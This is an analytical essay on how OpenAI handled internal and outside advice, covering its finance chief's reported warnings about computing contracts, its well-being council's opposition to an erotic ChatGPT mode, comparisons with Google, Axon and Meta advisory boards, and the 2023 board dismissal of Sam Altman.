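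By April 6, The Information had reported that Altman was leaving Friar out of some important financial meetings. Nusca quoted a passage that described her absence from one meeting as "notable and awkward" because she had been included in an earlier conversation on the same subject. The Information also reported that she doubted OpenAI should go public in late 2026, when many people expected it to. Altman and Friar denied the report and said they were "fully aligned", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss*.

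If the report was right, Altman was partly ignoring his finance chief rather than overruling her. But there are innocent reasons to keep a meeting small, and an executive who misses one meeting can still be heard at the next.

### Missed targets and a denial

The Wall Street Journal reported on April 27 that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, its ChatGPT revenue goal for that year, and several monthly revenue goals since. The paper also reported that Friar had told other leaders she was worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. She and other executives were trying to control spending, which put them at odds with Altman, according to the report.

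Directors had been asking similar questions. According to the Journal's sources, they had spent months examining the data-center deals and wanted to know why Altman was seeking even more computing power while growth slowed. The sources thought this closer oversight was already limiting what he could do.

Altman and Friar replied in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". They called the idea that they were divided "ridiculous". OpenAI told Bloomberg that the story was "prime clickbait" and that its consumer and business sales were "firing on all cylinders".

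It's hard to know how much weight to give this denial. Buying "as much compute as we can" leaves open how much OpenAI can afford, which is what Friar was reportedly worried about. She also could hardly have confirmed the story, because if OpenAI's own finance chief had said in public that the contracts might be unaffordable, lenders would have charged more to finance them, making them less affordable. The day after the story appeared, a new bond from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell to a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar because investors wondered whether OpenAI would keep buying.

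The newspaper reports have weaknesses too. Someone who leaks an argument usually has a side in it. Quartz, Bisnow and PYMNTS repeated the Journal's story but didn't independently support it, and The Information may have spoken to some of the same people. The Journal's account could be true even if there was no feud, though, because a finance chief can want all the computing power the company can afford and still think the company is close to that limit.

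It is also not known whether the directors' questions came from Friar. The Information listed eight directors in July 2026, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive among them, so Friar had no seat. Fama and Jensen would have wanted more executives on the board. One director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs an infrastructure investment firm and presumably knows what to ask about a data-center lease. If the Journal's sources are right, the board behaved much like the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. Delaware law would have let the directors approve the contracts even if they shared all of Friar's concerns.

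### How fast does revenue have to grow?

Friar reportedly warned that OpenAI might be unable to pay if its revenue didn't grow fast enough. A rough calculation shows how fast revenue would need to grow.

Suppose the $600 billion falls due over five years. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so the starting revenue has to be an estimate. In late August its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was a little over $40 billion after rising 35% since the start of July, according to Financial Times figures that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites. That implies about $30 billion at midyear. The year had started slowly, so $24 billion is a reasonable guess for the spring. For five years of revenue to equal the commitments, the growth rate *g* must satisfy

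24 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + (1 + *g*)³ + (1 + *g*)⁴ + (1 + *g*)⁵] = 600

Revenue would have to grow about 60% a year to cover the bill over five years, rising from $24 billion to about $252 billion in the fifth year. Starting from $30 billion would lower the required rate to about 50%. At 30% a year, which would be fast growth for most companies, five years of revenue would total $282 billion, less than half the bill.

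OpenAI's spending commitments and revenue have both risen since then. In December the Journal reported commitments of about $750 billion to the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of its story. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion. If the decade ends with 2030, OpenAI has four years left, and its revenue has to grow about 61% a year to cover the commitments. Revenue has roughly doubled since the spring, but the required growth rate has hardly changed because the commitments are larger and there is less time to pay them.

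Here is what that looks like if the payments are equal each year, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Payments | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 81 | 188 | −107 |
| 2028 | 130 | 188 | −165 |
| 2029 | 209 | 188 | −144 |
| 2030 | 336 | 188 | +5 |

Even if revenue grows that fast, OpenAI would need $165 billion from somewhere else by the end of 2028. It had just over $130 billion in cash at the end of September.

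The calculation is crude, and some of its simplifications favor OpenAI. It assumes OpenAI spends all its revenue on computing and none on salaries or other expenses. It also treats the latest annualized figure as a full year's revenue. If revenue grew smoothly from its present level instead of jumping each January, it would have to grow about 75% a year. If "the end of the decade" means 2029, revenue would have to slightly more than double every year.

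Other simplifications make things look worse than they are. Payments under real contracts probably start small and rise as the data centers open, which would shrink the early gap. OpenAI can also sell shares or borrow. Some of the commitments may be easier to escape than they appear, since suppliers would often rather renegotiate a contract than see a customer go bankrupt.

The revenue figure is uncertain. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a year's usage projected from recent data. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the number, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If customers use less next month, the projection can fall as quickly as it rose, but the payments can't fall with it.

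### The case for buying early

There is a case for Altman's position. Data centers take years to plan and build, so a developer has to order computing power before it knows how much it will need. If it orders too little, it can't serve its customers or train its next model on time, while rivals that ordered enough can. OpenAI told Bloomberg in April that more capacity would give customers a better product. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, who had been arranging many of the deals, told CNBC in 2025 that the build-out made programs like Apollo look "almost small in comparison", as Fortune (2025) reported.

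A careful finance chief and an ambitious chief executive can agree about likely demand and still disagree about a contract for computing power because they value customers differently. Suppose a block of computing power costs $10 billion a year and brings in $15 billion if customers want it. Ordering a block nobody needs loses $10 billion, while failing to order one that customers would have used forgoes $5 billion of profit, so the company should order only if the chance that customers will need it is above two-thirds. If the block would bring in $30 billion, it's worth ordering at any chance above one-third. At a 50% chance, an executive who expects $15 billion would reject the contract, and one who expects $30 billion would sign it. Altman might reasonably include years of later sales to customers who would otherwise go to Google or Anthropic.

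A finance chief would object that the example treats every block alike. A company can survive one useless block and probably two, but at some point one more will make it miss a payment, and then it may lose the whole business. So the more a company has already signed for, the more likely demand should be before it signs another contract.

Events in the summer of 2026 support Altman. OpenAI priced its GPT-5.6 model well below Anthropic's Fable 5 and attracted customers. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that, according to figures Friar gave at an investor conference, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 20% between June and July. Serving that many customers takes a great deal of computing power, much of which OpenAI presumably had to order well before it knew they would come.

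OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn, leaving annualized revenue at the end of November about where it had been two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's internal target. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of a newer model, GPT-6.2. Extra data centers don't help much if customers don't like the models they run. OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential" of the technology, and that its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter on an annualized basis.

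Anthropic's experience weighs against the view that the biggest buyer of computing power must win. In the spring its largest deal was a $100 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud service, according to *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026), a ThePrint opinion column that sides with Friar. In the second quarter Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI for the first time and made a small operating profit. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on operations in the following quarter, more than Anthropic had lost on operations in its entire history, according to Landymore.

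That shows a developer could overtake OpenAI without matching its commitments. Restraint may not have been the reason, because Anthropic also sold mostly to businesses, which pay more, and had a strong coding product. The comparison also doesn't establish what OpenAI should have done, because OpenAI has to serve more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing.

The column also compares the data-center boom to the 1999 rush to lay fiber-optic cable, much of which went unused for over a decade. The comparison may understate the risk for data centers. Unused cable stays in good condition, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer that buys them too early can't wait for demand to catch up.

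### Delaying the listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing. In August, Friar told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. CNBC reported this, citing two people familiar with her remarks, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She said the $122 billion the company had raised in March gave it flexibility, and called a listing "a milestone, another fundraise".

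Three weeks later Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". That week the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and people inside and outside the industry were calling for a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list.

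Friar got the timing she had reportedly wanted in April, but it's much less clear that she got it by persuading anybody. Safety can't be the whole explanation, because even before Coxon resigned she was telling staff that the listing would be in 2027. Slow growth is a weak explanation too, because revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. Under the condition Friar gave staff, growth like that should have brought the listing forward. Dina mentions a higher price as another motive, since OpenAI had earlier signaled it might wait until 2027 to get one. The money from March also made it easier to wait.

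Without the board minutes, any guess about how much Friar's advice influenced Altman would be worth little. By September nearly every consideration supported her advice, so he could follow it without giving up much of what he had planned. That makes it a poor test of whether he listens to her. A better test would be a decision where following her advice meant giving up something he badly wanted, most obviously computing power.

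Investors were clearly willing to buy shares in an AI developer in 2026. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion, and in early December its shares were trading 45% above the offering price. If OpenAI had listed in September, it could have sold its shares on the strength of its best quarter in some time, just before revenue stopped growing. That would have been bad for the people who bought them, some of whom would probably have sued. A finance chief has to answer to those shareholders every three months, so her advice to wait looks sound from her position. It's a closer call for a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

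### Spending after the warning

Someone at OpenAI seems to have been restraining its spending in early 2026. In March the company and Oracle confirmed that they had canceled an 800-megawatt expansion of a data-center campus in Abilene, Texas, because of trouble with financing and changes in OpenAI's demand forecast. In April OpenAI paused a project in Britain and backed out of leasing a data center in Norway. These decisions came before the Journal's story about the dispute, so the publicity didn't cause them. Friar's private warnings and the directors' questions may have contributed, but lenders who wouldn't finance the Abilene expansion on acceptable terms could have had the same effect without any internal pressure.

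The headline figure for commitments also fell, from the $1.4 trillion over eight years that Altman cited in November 2025 to $600 billion over five years by the spring. The column in ThePrint took this as a possible sign that he was listening to Friar. The cut looks smaller on a yearly basis. Spread evenly, the commitments fell from $175 billion a year to $120 billion, or by about a third.

The annual rate of planned spending then rose again. Commitments of $750 billion over the four years to 2030 come to about $188 billion a year, more than the rate Altman described in 2025. These totals come from different reports and may not count the same contracts, but they give little sign that the finance chief persuaded the company to show restraint.

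Friar has defended the spending in public. At an event in San Francisco around the start of December, she said that the purpose of investing in AI was to create future revenue, not an immediate return, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026), a brief Chinese news item. She may believe this entirely, since revenue of $50 billion could have reassured someone who worried in April about $24 billion. She also has a funding round to close, which gives her a reason to sound confident to investors.

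On December 3 Brockman sent staff a memo that sounds closer to the discipline Friar reportedly wanted. It replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main measure of success, according to Bloomberg's account in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Brockman told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan around six months instead of two years, since "two years is an eternity in AI".

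The memo's plan is to close the gap by raising revenue, without changing the computing contracts. If two years is an eternity, nobody at OpenAI can say much about revenue in 2030, yet the company has signed contracts that depend on it. Brockman could answer that this uncertainty is why a company should secure computing power, which it will need whichever products succeed. That's a fair answer as long as some product succeeds on a large enough scale.

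It's unclear whom Friar reports to now. Simo gave up her post in July, and an internal memo divided her product and business duties among Brockman, Friar and the strategy chief, Jason Kwon. Bloomberg reported the memo, though Reuters said it couldn't immediately verify the report (*OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave*, 2026). Friar may well report directly to Altman. But by late August Brockman had taken charge of nearly the whole commercial operation and answered only to Altman, as Parekh recounts. If Friar reported to Brockman, she would be bringing her doubts about computing contracts to one of the people who arranged them. Even if she doesn't, Brockman now has a large part in both the spending plan and the revenue that is supposed to pay for it, and a finance chief would need determination to tell the board that his spending and revenue figures don't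 match.

### Investors who can refuse

Outside investors have had a more visible effect on OpenAI's plans because the company needs their money. In April, some existing investors were uneasy about its $852 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times. By October, OpenAI was seeking new money at a $1.4 trillion valuation. It cut that target to $1.25 trillion after investors resisted, according to *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026), which also cites the Financial Times. Shares in AI companies were falling at the time, so investors may have been responding to the market as much as to OpenAI itself.

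OpenAI's asking price was cut to $1.25 trillion, at which the company would still be worth 47% more than in March. People close to the talks called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, with up to $30 billion coming from Coatue and investors in the United Arab Emirates (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By early December OpenAI was seeking $20 billion and struggling to raise it.

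An investor who thinks OpenAI is overvalued can decline to invest without having to convince Altman. SoftBank's Saudi and Abu Dhabi backers had similar leverage over the WeWork plan. Friar can tell Altman that a contract is too big, but Altman can still sign it if the board agrees.

The directors could also refuse, and an earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman for a few days in 2023. According to the ThePrint column, a second dismissal would be far too disruptive before a listing. If Altman agrees, the directors' questions about data centers are less threatening to him than their legal powers would suggest, and he has more reason to worry about the funding round.

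OpenAI can afford a disappointing funding round for now. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and at that pace $130 billion would last almost three years. But payments averaging $188 billion a year would use up the same cash in about eight months if no other money came in. Plenty of other money will come in, but Altman and Friar can no longer settle between themselves how much of it investors will provide.

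## What happens to the advice of outside expert councils?

Unlike investors, outside experts on an advisory council have no money to withhold. They can only argue, or resign and say why. OpenAI's well-being council had existed for three months when it opposed a product that Altman had already announced.

### A council and an announcement on the same day

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations, but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

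A few hours later, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the post surprised and frustrated OpenAI's staff. The council had met in person the week before, but if the staff didn't know about the post in advance, the council presumably didn't either.

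Altman had sounded different in August, when he said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He gave the avatar as an example of something that would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal. After the October post drew criticism, he argued that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI, and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films.

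In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and all eight members opposed it, according to the Journal. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". TechSpot reports that the council asked the company to reconsider the release, but OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

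OpenAI heard the council very late and overruled it. Altman had promised the product to the public three months earlier, which made the advice more embarrassing to follow. If See and colleagues are right about public commitments, the promise also made the advice easier to discount.

OpenAI had picked the eight experts for their knowledge of mental health, child development and technology's effects on people. Such a group would notice many of the same dangers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and nobody was there to speak for the adults who wanted the product. But the experts didn't object to everything. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credits the council with helping on a feature that alerts a person of the user's choosing when the user may need support.

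### What a 12% error rate means

The council's warning about minors can be checked against some numbers. OpenAI estimates users' ages with a model that looks at signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active and the age the user gave. According to the Journal, the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week:

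100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

So the system would have treated about 12 million minors a week as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotic chats, and some minors whom the system classified correctly would have borrowed a parent's account.

The 12% is the share of minors whom the system misclassifies as adults, not a share of all users. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) applies a rate of about 10% to all users and concludes that about 90 million people could be misclassified. Of the 900 million weekly users, 800 million are adults and 100 million are minors, so a 12% rate means 12 million misclassified minors. They make up about 1.5% of the 812 million accounts that the system treats as adult. The 12% and 1.5% figures describe the same 12 million children, and a company defending the system would naturally prefer to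 cite the smaller one.

OpenAI could let in fewer minors by demanding stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but it would then misclassify more adults. Suppose a stricter cutoff reduced the error for minors from 12% to 3% and wrongly treated 10% of adults as minors. The number of minors let through would fall to 3 million, but 80 million adults would have to prove their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that adults can do this with a selfie and that the company applies the teen protections when it is unsure, but it doesn't give an error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

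A separate age check for the erotic chats would have helped. Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that ChatGPT's app code included a planned check for users over 18. Even if that check had stopped nine out of ten misclassified minors, 1.2 million could still have reached the chats. The Next Web describes OpenAI's approach as relying on age prediction instead of strict identity checks, so it's unclear how strong the second check would have been.

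Later tests support the council's worry. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and promised, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), to automatically place users there if it estimated that they were under 18. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered accounts as adults and used them for many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may not look much like real teenagers' accounts, so this result doesn't give an error rate. The institute, which belongs to the children's media group Common Sense Media, also found in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, but this protection helps only the teenagers whom the system recognizes as teenagers.

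### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy, and her team wrote the rules for using its products. She told colleagues she opposed the erotic chats. According to the Journal's sources, she also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company couldn't adequately keep adult material from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

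OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was sex discrimination against a male employee. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the Journal. The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, adds that she had started a mentoring program for women at OpenAI in early 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions, but the program isn't evidence either way about how she treated her colleague.

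The timing looks bad for OpenAI, since she left in the same month that the council was objecting to the same product. But when a company plans something unpopular, many of its staff will oppose it, and some of them will leave for unrelated reasons. It isn't publicly known whether the discrimination complaint came before her objections, who investigated it, what happened to other executives who faced similar complaints, or whether Altman heard her objections directly.

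The executive's dismissal is evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent only if the complaint was a pretext, in which case the company punished her for doing her job. Colleagues who didn't know whether it was a pretext may still have become more careful about what they said, because people decide whether to object based on what they think happened to the last person who did.

### Why OpenAI gave up the plan

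OpenAI had planned to launch the erotic chats in December 2025. It moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March, saying that other work mattered to more users. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, quotes the company as still believing in "treating adults like adults" but needing more time. In late March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

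There were plenty of reasons for it to do so:

- The product was hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on material that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
- Some investors didn't see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Musk's xAI had just caused an international scandal when its chatbot Grok produced fake sexual images of real people, including children.
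- Some employees thought the product didn't fit OpenAI's mission. A senior one left over it and told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family, as Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* recounts.
- OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

OpenAI said it shelved its plans for an erotic chatbot to concentrate on its main products and to study the long-term effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment, on which it thought there was too little evidence. Dependence had also been one of the council's two main worries, but this overlap doesn't show that the council persuaded the company. Gus Hurwitz, a technology-law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios for *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) that he saw the retreat first as a pure business decision, made when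 OpenAI didn't want to alarm investors. OpenAI closed its Sora video app the same week, and the council is not known to have opposed that app. When AFP asked for more, the company had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

The objections may have stopped the launch only in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the erotic chats would earn $200 million and carry a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing $500 million. The expected legal cost is $50 million, so launching is worth $150 million. If the company's own experts had warned it of the danger, a jury would be angrier and the lawsuit would cost $1.5 billion. The expected legal cost would rise to $150 million, leaving the launch worth $50 million. If there were no warning but investors' dislike of the product cost the company $100 million, the launch would also be worth $50 million.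 With both the warning and the unhappy investors, it would lose $50 million. Neither objection would have stopped the launch alone, so it makes no sense to ask which one did.

We don't know whether the council was right about dependence, because OpenAI has not launched erotic chats in ChatGPT. Adults who want them can use smaller companies' products, some of which probably have worse safeguards, so keeping them out of ChatGPT may have prevented less harm than the council hoped. Its warning about minors has better support. In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

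### Google's nine days and Axon's resignations

Google's outside council ended before it could give any advice. In March 2019 the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions such as facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

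Employee dissent ended Google's council before anyone learned whether the company would take its advice. Google never revived the council and went back to relying mostly on internal reviews. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, a change that a working council would almost certainly have commented on.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board published a report advising against facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people. Axon agreed not to sell the feature.

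The next big disagreement came in 2022, when Axon asked the board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far more ambitious plan than the one the board had just rejected. The board objected publicly. Axon paused the project within days, but nine of the board's twelve members still resigned.

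The public row stopped Smith after the vote had failed to. Unlike most of the exits Hirschman had in mind, this one was informative, because the nine explained in detail why they were leaving, but they could resign only once. Axon set up a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, as the Associated Press reported. Axon called this early field research. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate and expert scrutiny. Axon had followed the advice it accepted in 2019 for six years. The technology had improved since then, so changing course wasn't necessarily wrong, but the people who gave the original advice were no longer there to judge whether it was.

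### A board whose rulings bind

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has much more power. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and publishes its rulings. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless that would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's general policies. Meta can refuse those, but must answer publicly, normally within 60 days. Meta funds the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes.

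The board used these powers in its best-known case. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

Even so, the largest decisions stay with Meta. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had made the changes hastily and had not said whether it had first examined their effects on human rights, but it could only make recommendations about them. In January 2026 the board took up a permanent account ban for the first time. This extended its work beyond individual posts, but it was still ruling on cases rather than products.

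If OpenAI's council had had the same powers, it still couldn't have forbidden erotic chats. It could have overturned OpenAI's decision about a particular conversation, but it could only have made a recommendation about the whole product. The powers would still have been useful, because OpenAI would have had to explain publicly, by about March, why it was going ahead against unanimous advice.

### Choosing how a council works

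Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, divide the problem into five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it has. They set out options for each instead of recommending one model. The four councils differ most on these points:

| | Google (2019) | Axon (2018–22) | OpenAI (from 2025) | Meta (from 2020) |
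|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | Google | Axon | OpenAI | Meta chose the chairs, then the rest jointly with them |
| Advice before the decision? | Never gave any | Yes on the police trial | After the public announcement | Reviews decisions already made |
| Must the company answer? | No such duty announced | Not bound to, but did in 2019 | No such duty announced | Yes |
| Can it publish? | Google planned a report | Yes | No such right announced | Yes |
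| Does anything bind? | No | No | No | Rulings on individual posts |

A company that must follow its experts' advice has reason to tell them less, ask them narrower questions, or choose people who are unlikely to refuse, as Adams and Ferreira's model of boards would predict. Meta could accept binding rulings partly because no single post matters much to its profits. It's hard to imagine a developer giving eight psychologists a veto over a major product, and if one did, it would probably choose psychologists who were unlikely to use the veto.

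Advice is easier to follow when a company asks for it early. If OpenAI had consulted its council before Altman's post, following the advice would have meant dropping an idea that nobody outside had heard of. OpenAI could have done this without giving anyone a veto. Yet companies often set up councils to help with the consequences of decisions they have already made. OpenAI announced its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* in September 2026 to guide how the company reviews and communicates its AI's mathematical results, when the model producing those results was already at work.

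A right to publish would also have changed the well-being case a great deal. The public learned of the council's objections from a newspaper, two months late, and only because someone leaked them. Experts who can publish don't depend on leaks, and a company that knows this has a reason to settle the disagreement first. But executives may be less frank with people who might write about them.

### Do councils only protect reputations?

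Critics charge that companies use these councils for show, and much about OpenAI's council supports the charge. The company chose the members, announced their names and universities, and promised them no power. It has publicly credited them with helping to decide which parental controls to build first, how to word alerts to parents, and how to design the trusted-contact feature. Such advice improves products without blocking any. When the council advised against a product, OpenAI told the members it was going ahead.

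The council's membership has also changed. OpenAI's announcement now lists six members, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and doesn't explain why. By August 2026 Johansen was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She may well have more influence there than she had as an outsider. But if a council seat can lead to a job at OpenAI, members have the same reason to agree with the company that Prendergast's employees have to agree with their boss. Nothing suggests that this incentive affected the council's advice in January, when the opposition was unanimous.

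But a company that borrows experts' reputations also gives them leverage over it, so the charge is too simple. OpenAI couldn't easily dismiss worries about erotic chatbots as prudishness, as it could have if they came from strangers, because it had introduced these people as leading researchers on healthy uses of AI. Once newspapers reported their opposition, any investor or plaintiff's lawyer could quote it. Axon's experts had the same advantage when they resigned. Google's council had no chance to gain that standing, and Google could close it with few consequences.

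An expert council's disagreement can sway a company only if it becomes public, and it works best on companies that care what outsiders think. In March 2026, OpenAI was raising money and preparing to go public, so it cared a lot. A developer with plenty of cash, no lawsuits and a council bound to secrecy could hear the same unanimous warning and still launch on schedule.

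## What happened when executives' warnings reached OpenAI's board in 2023?

Unlike OpenAI's expert council, which could only object, its board could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, after two of his most senior colleagues told the independent directors that he couldn't be trusted. He returned within five days. Most of the people involved have since given their accounts under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

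### A board without shareholders

In 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Altman, Greg Brockman (who chaired the board) and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. These three were independent and held no equity in the company, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023).

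Microsoft had put billions of dollars into the business, but it couldn't vote the directors out because they ran a nonprofit, which has no owners. Dismissing the chief executive took four of the board's six votes, so the three independent directors needed one of the insiders, and Sutskever was the only plausible one.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Sutskever, a subordinate, was unwilling to take his concerns to a board that was friendly with Altman, whereas Adams and Ferreira's model describes a chief executive who tells the board less when it is unfriendly.

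### From Murati to Sutskever to the board

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, first complained to Altman himself, in a September 2022 document that nobody else could see. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that the company talked about focus but tried to do everything at once. She also wanted to hear any concerns about her work from him, not from other people. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes the document at length. Murati stood by it at the trial and described her concerns as "completely management related".

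By the autumn of 2023 she had taken her complaints to Sutskever. He testified that he had talked to her about removing Altman "for a long time" and had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He then approached Toner, and after some discussion the independent directors asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and pitting them against one another, and he thought they should dismiss him. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

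The warning reached the directors without any manager softening it, but Sutskever hadn't checked much of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One passage gave a reason for Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Murati had attributed this account to Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever passed it on without asking Lightcap. Another passage was about Jason Kwon's views, and Sutskever hadn't spoken to him either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

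The directors also talked to Murati, so they could easily have counted her evidence twice. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an executive is four times as likely to make it if it's true as if it's false. One executive's word raises the chance to 80%. A second executive who saw the same thing himself would raise it to 94%. If he is only repeating what the first told him, it stays at 80%, however senior he is.

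### Learning about ChatGPT from Twitter

Toner and McCauley also had their own experiences to draw on. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had been extremely concerned about the release. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so her word alone wouldn't carry much weight in his lawsuit, but on this point it matches Toner's.

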